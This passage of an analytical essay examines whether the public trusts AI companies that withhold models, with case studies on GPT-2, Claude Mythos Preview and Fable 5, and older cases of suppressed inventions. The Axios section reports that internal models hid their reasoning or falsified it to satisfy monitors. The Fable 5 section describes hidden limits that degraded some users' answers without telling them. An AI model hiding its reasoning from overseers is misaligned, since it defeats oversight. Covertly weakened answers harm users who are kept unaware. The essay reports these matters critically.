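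A later experiment by de Fine Licht, *Transparency actually* (2014), had less encouraging results. Among its 1,099 participants, those who thought a decision process was open considered it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But participants' impressions of openness depended mostly on cues, such as an outside source's statement that the process was open, and much less on how open it really was. Actual openness had no direct effect on whether people accepted the decision.

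A company that merely gets someone to call it transparent could earn as much public trust as one that opens its records. Honest outside reviewers are therefore valuable, because most people will rely on what the reviewers say without reading the evidence. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?* combined the results of 75 studies of public-sector performance information in a meta-analysis and found that the information tended to have stronger effects when a third party provided it.

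Openness can also backfire. De Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?* (2014), brings together five experiments with mixed results, including negative effects in some life-and-death decisions. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) argues that openness works less well when a decision trades off people's lives or well-being. It links this to research on taboo trade-offs, which set something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. If a company published its estimate of the deaths a biological model might cause alongside the revenue it would lose by withholding the model, people might trust it less for weighing lives against money, even if the calculation was sound.

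Across the wider literature, openness increases trust only slightly on average. Wang and Guan (2022), in *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, combined 436 results from 49 studies of governments and found an average effect of 0.13. The effect was weaker for openness about decision-making, the kind most relevant to withholding. Three experiments in *Transparency and trust* suggested that openness is a "hygiene factor", meaning that its presence did not increase trust, but people disappointed by how open the government was could trust it less.

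A right to information also doesn't seem to reassure people who don't use it. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two experiments in which American adults read about freedom-of-information law or open government data. Their trust in government agencies stayed about the same or fell slightly.

People also accept a decision more readily when they like the result. In the survey experiments of *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, respondents who got the outcome they wanted found the decision much more acceptable than those who did not. Pfeuffer and colleagues found the same pattern when 929 people judged AI systems that allocated resources. Whether the outcome favoured the participant predicted trust and acceptance better than any other single factor they tested. An organisation that receives a restricted model is therefore likely to find the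 selection fairer than one that doesn't, even if both read the same explanation. Some of the anger at restricted access may be about losing out, and a better explanation of the process would not remove that anger.

### Narratives that absorb contrary evidence

Some suspicions persist no matter what is disclosed. In their 2009 article *Conspiracy Theories: Causes and Cures*, the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule called conspiracy theories self-sealing, because a believer can treat evidence against a theory as part of the plot. The believer can reason that anyone powerful enough to arrange the conspiracy could also issue denials, forge documents and recruit experts.

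A suppression narrative about AI can work in the same way. Suppose someone believes that a company is hiding an extraordinary model from the public. If the company denies it, the believer says that a company hiding a model would deny it. If an outside evaluator finds nothing, the believer concludes that the company hid the model from the evaluator or paid for the answer. If the company releases a strong model, the believer concludes that it kept a better one.

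The believer is right to ignore a denial that the company would issue whether or not it was hiding something, but wrong to count opposite observations as support for the same theory. If a company's refusal to admit an auditor makes concealment more likely, its agreement to admit one must make concealment at least a little less likely, so it is a mistake to become more suspicious in both cases.

The redaction studies suggest that few people are so closed to evidence. Even participants who agreed that a small, secretive group decides much of what happens in the world, or that politics is a struggle between good and evil, believed less in the missile story after reading the complete documents. In the 2015 study, their average belief fell by about 0.30 points, and everyone else's by 0.28. In 2014 their average fell less than other people's, and the documents did nothing to convince them that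 the government had investigated thoroughly, but that difference did not recur in 2015. The scale measures a mild tendency, so scoring high on it does not make someone a committed activist.

Sunstein and Vermeule blamed such beliefs largely on isolation, since people who hear from only a few like-minded sources may reason sensibly from what little they know. They proposed that government agents should enter extremist groups, openly or anonymously, and raise doubts. If they did so anonymously, officials would be covertly trying to influence opinion, and groups that discovered this would have good evidence for their suspicions. An AI company that secretly paid commentators to defend its safety decisions would run the same risk.

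Several philosophers object to treating conspiracy theories as a defective kind of belief. Charles Pigden has argued since the 1990s that history is full of conspiracies, including coups, assassinations and the Watergate cover-up. A person who refused on principle to believe in conspiracies would have to reject much of the historical record. M R. X. Dentith, in *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), defends a similar position, particularism, which holds that each theory should be judged on its own evidence and that calling a suspicion a conspiracy theory doesn't count against it.

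Sunstein and Vermeule accepted that some conspiracy theories are true and aimed their proposals at the false and harmful ones. But it is hard to tell the two apart before the facts are known. Brian Keeley offered a partial test in a 1999 article. He agreed that missing evidence does not disprove a conspiracy theory, since conspirators do hide evidence. But as contrary evidence accumulates, the believer has to assume that more and more people and institutions are lying, and eventually that assumption becomes harder to accept than the official account.

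The test separates claims about AI that can sound alike. One is the suspicion that a company uses a stronger model internally than it sells. Keeping that secret requires only that its staff stay fairly quiet, and Mills's sources confirmed the suspicion for two companies. Another is the belief that every leading company has had superhuman AI for a decade. Thousands of employees, many of whom have moved to rival firms, would have had to keep that secret, along with chip suppliers and investors. Evidence against the narrower suspicion would also be much easier to find, because an auditor could check one company's records.

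### From governments to AI companies

The experiments on secrecy come mostly from political science, but AI companies, unlike governments, have products to sell, and this affects what people infer. When a government blacks out part of a crash report, a suspicious reader assumes that the redactions hide something important. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a comparison of how much AI companies disclose, notes that publishing test results helps them market their products. A suspicious reader of a company's redacted report may therefore conclude that the redactions hide nothing. Nyhan and colleagues asked only about a cover-up, so their results are relevant to the insider reading and the suppression narrative but provide little evidence about the publicity reading.

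The participants also had substantial documents to read, including a radio transcript and radar evidence. The public often has much less evidence about AI. The index found that only 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Redactions may matter less when so few documents exist, and the more common problem is probably complete silence, which these experiments did not study.

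Another difference is that Nyhan and colleagues chose a case with no credible evidence of misconduct, so they could treat greater suspicion as a move away from the truth. With a withheld model, suspicion may be justified. A company disclosure that lowers suspicion is an improvement only if the suspicion was mistaken. Measuring trust alone doesn't show whether an explanation was honest or just effective public relations.

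The closest recent experiments with AI are about disclosing its use. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed notice. People checked sources more often with either notice, and most often with the detailed one. The sample was small, so the result needs replication, and it concerns newsrooms that use AI rather than firms that build it. Still, the extra checking suggests that lower trust is not always a failure. Readers who learn more about how a company tested its model may trust it less because the details revealed real weaknesses, and may then look for better evidence.

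Researchers do not yet seem to have run the most obvious experiment, which would show people the same announcement of a withheld model with and without redactions, a stated reason or an outside evaluator's report. They would need to ask separately whether people believe that the ability exists, that it is dangerous and that the company is withholding the model for safety reasons. Redactions might convince some readers that the company is hiding a powerful model and others that it has no such model. Both reactions would lower trust, so a single question about trust would not distinguish them.

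## How people have read AI companies' decisions not to release

Without such experiments, the best evidence is how people reacted when companies withheld real models. Most recorded reactions come from researchers, journalists and rival companies, many of whom had a stake in the matter. These reactions show which arguments people made, but not how much of the public agreed.

### GPT-2 and the first accusations of hype

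On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold this model, its training data and its training code. It released a version less than a tenth of the size.

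OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). But it said it was unsure of its decision, and it admitted that GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to write something good. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of the model's samples were reasonable.

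Specialists disagreed about how impressive GPT-2 was. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching the output of similar programs in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, so GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns came as a shock. Others complained within a day, in posts that the technology site Packt Hub collected. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and of hyping its work as if nobody had done anything like it before. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the work good but thought that withholding the model inflated its importance, prevented replication and let OpenAI "talk about saving the world".

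Anandkumar questioned GPT-2's ability, while Riedl accepted it but questioned OpenAI's motive. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, found both complaints common among academic specialists (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, 2019). He agreed that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier program, but said every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it. He thought that showing what is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology.

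Howard did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. He estimated that building a copy would cost about $100,000, including trial and error, so withholding the model would give everyone a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But he thought the most likely misuse was a disinformation campaign by a foreign government, which could still build its own model. Withholding would also stop smaller groups that might use the model to detect and answer such a campaign.

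The digital-rights group EFF objected mainly to how OpenAI had withheld the full model. OpenAI had let a few journalists use it before publishing the research, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Independent researchers did not get this access, and OpenAI gave them a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. EFF also rejected the company's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means keeping a flaw quiet until the software's maker has repaired it. But nobody could repair society's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

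In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. He worried about astroturfing, in which an organisation fakes popular support for its cause. People had exposed one such campaign because its comments all followed nearly the same format, but GPT-2 could make every comment different. Zelikman expected someone to copy the model within months, and accepted that governments and large companies could build their own. He still thought the decision was useful, because it gave lawmakers some time and let the field practise on a case where little was at stake.

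### What OpenAI learned from the staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-2 in stages. It gave selected research partners the full model before releasing it to the public.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full model | Some of OpenAI's reasons or findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Feared large-scale misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar model |
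| August | 774 million | 50% | Had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Full model only slightly more convincing than the August one |

Researchers at Cornell University tested how credible people found GPT-2's writing. In one group of readers, 72% judged its articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, OpenAI reported in August. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to GPT-2 with a human editor. The researchers also asked people to rate the credibility of each version's output out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain from the August version to the full model as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people could already do.

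Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. Yet OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's possible use for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had used it that way.

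The public did not yet have the full model, so the lack of misuse could mean either that the model was harmless or that withholding it had worked. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Opinion was still divided in August, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) shows. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI (an industry body that included OpenAI), called the staged release a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had helped to recreate the model at Brown University, argued that withholding it slowed work on detecting fake text more than it slowed efforts to copy the model. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also staged the release of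 a similar model.

The documented criticism is that OpenAI courted the press before giving independent researchers enough information to check its claims, and that others could copy the model fairly soon. There is no comparable support for the stronger allegation that OpenAI invented the danger to get attention. A company seeking only publicity would have had little reason to dwell so much on its own doubts or to commission research that could prove it wrong.

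### Whether the worries of 2019 came true

GPT-2 is now the usual example of an AI company raising a false alarm, because OpenAI eventually released the full model and no disaster followed. But OpenAI's prediction about this kind of technology held up better than its decision to withhold that one model.

People did use text generators in the ways OpenAI had listed, but years later and with much stronger models. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped taking submissions because people were flooding it with machine-written stories. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and comments. None of them seemed to have gained much of an audience by using the models, and the political effect was smaller than many people had feared.

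Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, came to a similar view. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his argument that well-informed forecasts about AI tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have often been wrong about when, at what scale and how severely. Clark called this "a big problem" for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

The earlier case suggests that listeners should take a developer seriously about the type of harm but be more sceptical when it describes the harm as imminent, which is a more useful lesson than "they were wrong last time". One case can't establish a general rule, though, and misleading text is a different hazard from a program that breaks into computers.

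### Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Clark and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, later helped found Anthropic, so when Anthropic withheld a model, critics could hold the GPT-2 episode against some of the same people.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The company believed the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The eleven outside launch partners for Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

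Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". He wrote that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had warned of severe consequences for economies and national security, but had not made so strong a claim. As in 2019, some of the most dramatic claims came from the press, and sceptics then blamed the company for the whole impression of danger.

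Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* described Mythos Preview as the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer had delayed general release for fear of disrupting society. The newsletter called the 2019 concern about GPT-2 "overblown" but found that Anthropic had made a credible case this time. In AbuAssar's *GPT-2* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one participant thought caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what robust text generation would do. The participant considered the talk of danger in 2026 a "marketing gimmick" because people by then understood language models better. But we can learn little from experience with machine-written text about what happens when a model can find flaws in operating systems.

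EFF's complaint about "responsible disclosure" also has less force against Anthropic. Software has owners who can repair its flaws, and Anthropic had reported its findings to them. It could cite specific flaws that they had already repaired. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had tested the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it. OpenAI had no comparable evidence of harm in February 2019.

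The computer scientist and author Cal Newport made the fullest case for reading non-release as publicity. He argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit security flaws was not new. In 2024, researchers had reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown flaws. On one standard security test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress.

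He was right that the ability had a history, and Anthropic's announcement also described it as the result of a trend. But the size of the improvement depends on how it is measured. By the same two scores, the share of failed tasks fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. On the Firefox test, the success rate rose much more, from below 1% to 72%.

Most of the successful attacks in the Firefox test relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers had since repaired, and the test left out the browser's other layers of defence. Without those two flaws, the success rate was 4.4%, a figure that the security blog flyingpenguin found in a footnote on page 52 of Anthropic's technical report. Anthropic published both success rates but gave the higher one far more prominence. That emphasis exaggerated the result, but it falls well short of showing that the company made up the ability.

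Newport also relied on reports that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. A commenter pointed out that two of these reports described the same experiment, and that the researchers had shown the small models where to look. The publicity reading can therefore spread the same way as the alarm it criticises, through commentators who repeat a striking result without checking its source. Newport advises discounting almost everything AI companies claim until someone independent has checked it, and this applies equally well to claims made by their critics.

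Sam Altman, chief executive of rival OpenAI, also called Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening to drop a bomb on people, then selling them a $100 million bomb shelter, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He added that OpenAI would err on the side of broader releases. Five months later, OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra to trusted testers. Altman may have changed his mind once his own company had a comparable model, but his April remark is poor evidence that Anthropic was insincere.

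Anthropic's later conduct gave the sceptics a stronger argument. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. It may have finished the safeguards that week, or have had a stricter standard in mind in the earlier post, but readers who had taken the warning at face value had reason to feel misled.

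### Complaints of a cartel

Altman also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group. This insider reading doesn't fit easily with the charge of marketing, because if Mythos Preview was nothing special, the chosen partners gained little from having it.

*Cartel or Not?*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that cheap models could already find the same flaws as Anthropic's withheld model, and that Anthropic had given its partners an unfair advantage. A company in Project Glasswing could scan its competitors' products as well as its own, and so learn about their weaknesses before the rest of the market. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete with one another, and all had access. Anthropic also paid for its partners' early use of the model through credits and controlled how they would disclose their findings. The post suggests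 that this might count as collusion under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, although the blogger notes that he is not a lawyer.

The facts about membership, credits and prices come from Anthropic's announcement, where the company also said that partners would share information with each other where they could. The blogger inferred the rest, and pointed to no agreement to fix prices or divide up a market and no case of a partner using the model against a competitor. Anthropic's terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. The programme also grew to about 200 organisations within two months, while a cartel would normally want to stay small.

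The blogger's argument about the norms of his profession was stronger. Security researchers usually avoid publicity until a flaw is fixed, but Anthropic announced its findings while most of the flaws were still open, and launched a product at the same time. The blogger also deserves some credit for publicly correcting a mistake. He had suggested that an older model might have found one of the flaws Anthropic showcased, and he revised the post after Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, wrote to confirm that Mythos Preview had found it.

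Understanding AI gave a more careful version of the insider reading. It noted that competitors can learn something about how a model works from each release. After OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, rivals copied the main ideas within months. A company with a lead therefore has reason not to release its best model. Anthropic reportedly did something like this in 2024, when it sold smaller models and kept a larger one for internal use. The newsletter also quoted a leaked draft in which Anthropic described the new model as "very expensive for us to serve".

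These motives are hard to separate from safety because Anthropic's written policy calls for the same behaviour. According to Understanding AI, the policy commits the company to delay a model with significant capabilities if no competitor has released one, until it has a strong argument for going ahead or loses its lead. A cautious developer might well adopt this rule, since a release by the leader adds more danger than one by a follower. But under the rule, Anthropic holds its models back at the very time when it would profit most from keeping them to itself.

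### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

In June, Anthropic's own documents provided evidence for the insider reading. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks. Readers soon noticed a paragraph about the hidden limits on help with "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which stated that the limits would "not be visible to the user".

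The document named three ways Anthropic could weaken the answers: altering the user's request before the model processed it, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction with steering vectors, or making small trained adjustments to the model itself. Anthropic estimated that these hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. By contrast, it told users when a request about cybersecurity or biology went to an older model.

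That is about three requests in 10,000, but they came from the people best placed to judge the company's safety claims in public. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that safety had been hype used to justify monopoly, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, thought concentrating such abilities slowed science and harmed humanity. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect took the message to be "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

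Howard, who had been undecided about GPT-2 in 2019, objected this time. He pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He thought this would advance the technology anyway and worsen the imbalance of power.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". The company said it would now treat these requests openly, like those about cybersecurity. It recorded the change in its revised *System Card* (2026) on 11 June.

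Anthropic also explained why it had chosen secrecy, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can test it repeatedly for weaknesses, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch sooner and block fewer legitimate requests by mistake. The company warned that users might see more of these mistakes after the change. Openness could therefore mean more wrongly blocked requests for some users, but the old policy had given them no chance to notice an error and go elsewhere.

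Critics were right on the central point that Anthropic, which presented itself as cautious, had arranged for its product to give some customers worse answers without telling them at the time. Some critics called this "secret sabotage", but the policy was not entirely secret, because Anthropic had described it in a public document. That document was 319 pages long, though, and few customers would have read it before using the product.

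Anthropic's motive is harder to establish. It said it was concerned that Fable 5 would help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, but admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. In the same document, it judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers and had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. Those findings make the danger look less urgent, though a model could help a weaker competitor more than it helps Anthropic.

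*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, considered the restriction legitimate whether the reason was safety, competition or both, and called only the concealment a serious mistake. Lambert disagreed in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to limit its product, but thought that its uneven treatment of different risks made this limit look like a way to entrench its position. He later praised the quick reversal but said it did not fully restore trust. *Behold Mythos!* compared the limits to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing software, an objection that applies to the visible limits too.

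### The Axios report of November 2026

By November the argument had shifted to models the public had never seen. On the 24th, Madison Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, including some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

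Neither company denied that such models existed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

More than two dozen sources is a large number for a story of this kind, and people outside the companies can see evidence for part of the claim. Mills noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and that Anthropic had used one of its own unreleased models on the Riemann hypothesis. These results show that the companies had stronger models than they were selling, at least for mathematics, but not that those models were uncontrollable. Readers have only the word of unnamed people for that, and Mills did not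 say how many of them worked at each company or had seen the tests themselves.

Axios gave the story two headlines. On the page, it described the models as "too powerful to ever release", while in the title for shared links it said employees feared the models were "too unsafe to release". The first headline fits a suppression narrative, in which a few companies permanently keep an extraordinary technology to themselves. The article does not support the word "ever", since some of the insiders thought the problems were fixable and the companies were still debating what to do.

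The insider reading has more support. Mills reported that some people saw keeping the most advanced AI inside the top companies as a solution, with outsiders getting access through products for business, science and other fields. The companies would then have the full abilities of their models, and everyone else would get what the companies chose to sell. But this was a proposal, and the article contains no evidence that either company had adopted it for profit. Employees who distrusted their executives feared that the executives would put profit ahead of safety. In a dispute over release, that mostly means releasing too much, which is nearly the opposite of hiding the technology out of greed.

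### What polls measure

Very little of this shows what the public thinks. The people who protested about Fable 5 were mostly AI researchers and developers, and the limits affected a tiny share of users. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Robert Scoble, a technology blogger, had never seen "the AI community so angry" about a major release, but that community is a small and unusual part of the population. Readers of a newspaper column or a security blog are not a representative sample either.

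The largest relevant survey is Anthropic's own. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025, in every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. The sampling error on that figure is only about 0.3 percentage points in either direction, but a large sample doesn't correct for other problems, such as differences between people who join online panels and people who don't.

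The survey can't measure reactions to Mythos Preview, Fable 5 or the Axios report, because YouGov finished it months before the first of them. It was also about AI in general. The most common fears were losing jobs to AI (64%) and becoming dependent on it for thinking (56%). Anthropic gave neither as a reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

People may also believe companies' warnings without trusting their decisions. Someone who fully believes a warning but thinks a private company should not be the one to decide would still count among the 85% who did not express trust.

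It is unclear whether any pollster in 2026 asked the public specifically about withholding, for example whether people believe a company that calls its model too dangerous to release, or who they think should have access to such a model. Without such polling, there is no good basis for saying that the public sees these decisions mainly as caution, publicity or hoarding.

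## Secret patents, classified research and suppressed inventions: which suspicions proved right

People who suspect an AI company of hiding a powerful model often point to older technologies that really were hidden. Many of those secrets have since come out, so we can compare what people suspected with what was true.

### The light-bulb cartel

In 1924 the world's major light-bulb makers, including Osram in Germany and Philips in the Netherlands, formed what became known as the Phoebus cartel. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) describes research on it by Markus Krajewski, a professor of media studies. By early 1925 the members had agreed to set the life of an ordinary household bulb at 1,000 hours, down from the 1,500 to 2,000 hours that had been common. They sent samples to a central laboratory and paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long.

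Few people outside the industry knew about the cartel until Thomas Pynchon put it in his 1973 novel *Gravity's Rainbow*, where it hunts an immortal light bulb called Byron. A writer for The Paris Review (2014) had assumed Pynchon made the cartel up. Krajewski wondered whether it was real, and his research showed that it was.

The cartel's motive is harder to establish, because a hotter filament burns out sooner but gives more light for the same electricity. By a common engineering approximation, running a bulb 5% below its design voltage doubles its life but cuts its light by about 16% and its power use by only 8%. Getting the light of a 60-watt bulb from these longer-lived bulbs would take about 6 extra kilowatt-hours every 1,000 hours and save half the price of a bulb. The longer-lived bulbs therefore save money only if a bulb costs more than about 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

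Britain's Monopolies Commission reported on the lamp industry in 1951. Members of one trade association supplied about 60% of the country's lamps and restricted competition in several ways, according to the minister's summary in Hansard (1951), the record of Parliament. But the commission found that any standard bulb life had to be a compromise, and it dismissed the charge of planned obsolescence as "misconceived", according to the encyclopedia article *Phoebus cartel*. Krajewski thinks the evidence points to profit. The fines support him, since companies that believed 1,000 hours was best for customers would have had less need to punish anyone who offered more. A defender could reply that customers notice when a bulb burns out but not when it wastes electricity.

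The suspicion was right about the secret agreement and the bulbs' shorter life, and probably right about the motive. The popular claim that the companies suppressed an everlasting bulb is wrong. Any maker could build a bulb that lasted for decades by making it very dim.

### Water-fuelled cars and miracle carburettors

The light-bulb story often appears alongside inventions that never worked. Conversable Economist quotes a character in the 1951 film *The Man in the White Suit* who asks what happened to "the car that runs on water with a pinch of something else", so the legend is at least as old as the film.

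The best-known water-fuelled car belonged to Stanley Meyer, an Ohio inventor who said his device split water into hydrogen and oxygen and ran an engine on the hydrogen. A car can't gain energy this way, because splitting water takes at least as much energy as burning the hydrogen releases. Two investors sued Meyer, and in 1996 an Ohio court found that he had committed fraud and ordered him to repay them. When he died suddenly in 1998, some of his followers said he had been poisoned, but the coroner found that he had died of a cerebral aneurysm.

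The belief that oil companies suppressed a miracle carburettor is a less obvious mistake. In the 1930s the Canadian inventor Charles Nelson Pogue patented carburettors that vaporised petrol before it reached the engine, and newspapers reported that a car fitted with one could travel more than 200 miles on a gallon. A US gallon of petrol contains about 34 kilowatt-hours of energy, so 200 miles per gallon means 0.17 kilowatt-hours per mile. An efficient modern electric car uses about 0.25. Pogue's car would have had to use less than that, despite a heavy 1930s body and an engine that lost most of its energy as heat. A carburettor can't improve mileage much, because ordinary engines already burn nearly all their fuel.

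Both men's designs were published in patents that expired long ago, so anyone may build them. If the inventors left the crucial step out of their patents, as a believer may argue, then every carmaker in a country without oil, and every army that has to haul fuel to a battlefield, must have missed the same step or agreed to keep quiet about it. At that point, the suspicion becomes harder to accept than the official account on Brian Keeley's test.

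### The Invention Secrecy Act

The US government keeps some patent applications secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and people who believe in suppressed inventions often cite the number of these applications. Substrate Hub's *Patent Suppression Cross-Reference*, for instance, lists patent suppression as "officially confirmed".

1. Patent office staff screen new applications and let defence agencies inspect any that might affect national security.

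2. If an agency concludes that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the office issues a secrecy order. It then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the order ends, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016), which tracks government secrecy, explains. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

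3. The order lasts one year, and the office can renew it for another year at a time, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*. The law sets no limit on the number of renewals.

4. An inventor whose application would otherwise have earned a patent can claim compensation from the agency, both for the damage that the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention. If the two sides can't agree on an amount, the inventor can sue.

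The government had used similar powers in wartime. The patent office lifted more than 6,500 secrecy orders in 1945, according to the article *Invention Secrecy Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, but the number in force had risen again to nearly 2,400 by 1951. At the end of the 2025 fiscal year it was 6,543, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law. The detailed figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. "John Doe" orders cover private inventors' work in which the government has no property interest.

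| Fiscal year | New orders | Of which "John Doe" | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

The office lifted 81 orders in these five years, an average of less than 0.3% of those in force each year. Critics are right to complain that an annual review that almost always ends in renewal is a weak safeguard. They also have a case on free speech, because the John Doe orders forbid private people to talk about their own work. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) noted that nobody had yet successfully challenged these orders in court.

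But the figures give little support to the idea that the government is suppressing civilian inventions. Only 76 of the 674 new secrecy orders, about 11%, applied to private inventors. Most of the rest covered work in which the government already had an interest, such as a defence contractor's. In 2024 the largest group of new orders, 145 of the 356, concerned export control.

Substrate Hub relies on a leaked 1971 list that told the patent office which applications to show the defence agencies, in categories such as power supply and propulsion. The list included solar cells more than 20% efficient, which people can now buy for their roofs, so an invention could be on it without disappearing from the market. However, the government has not released its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in its review of the 2018 figures, so outsiders can't rule out that some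 orders cover useful civilian technology. The government could resolve much of this doubt by publishing the number of orders in each technical field, which would reveal very little about any single invention.

### A secret that outsiders reinvented

Governments keep far more research secret by never applying for a patent. One of the most important examples comes from GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own.

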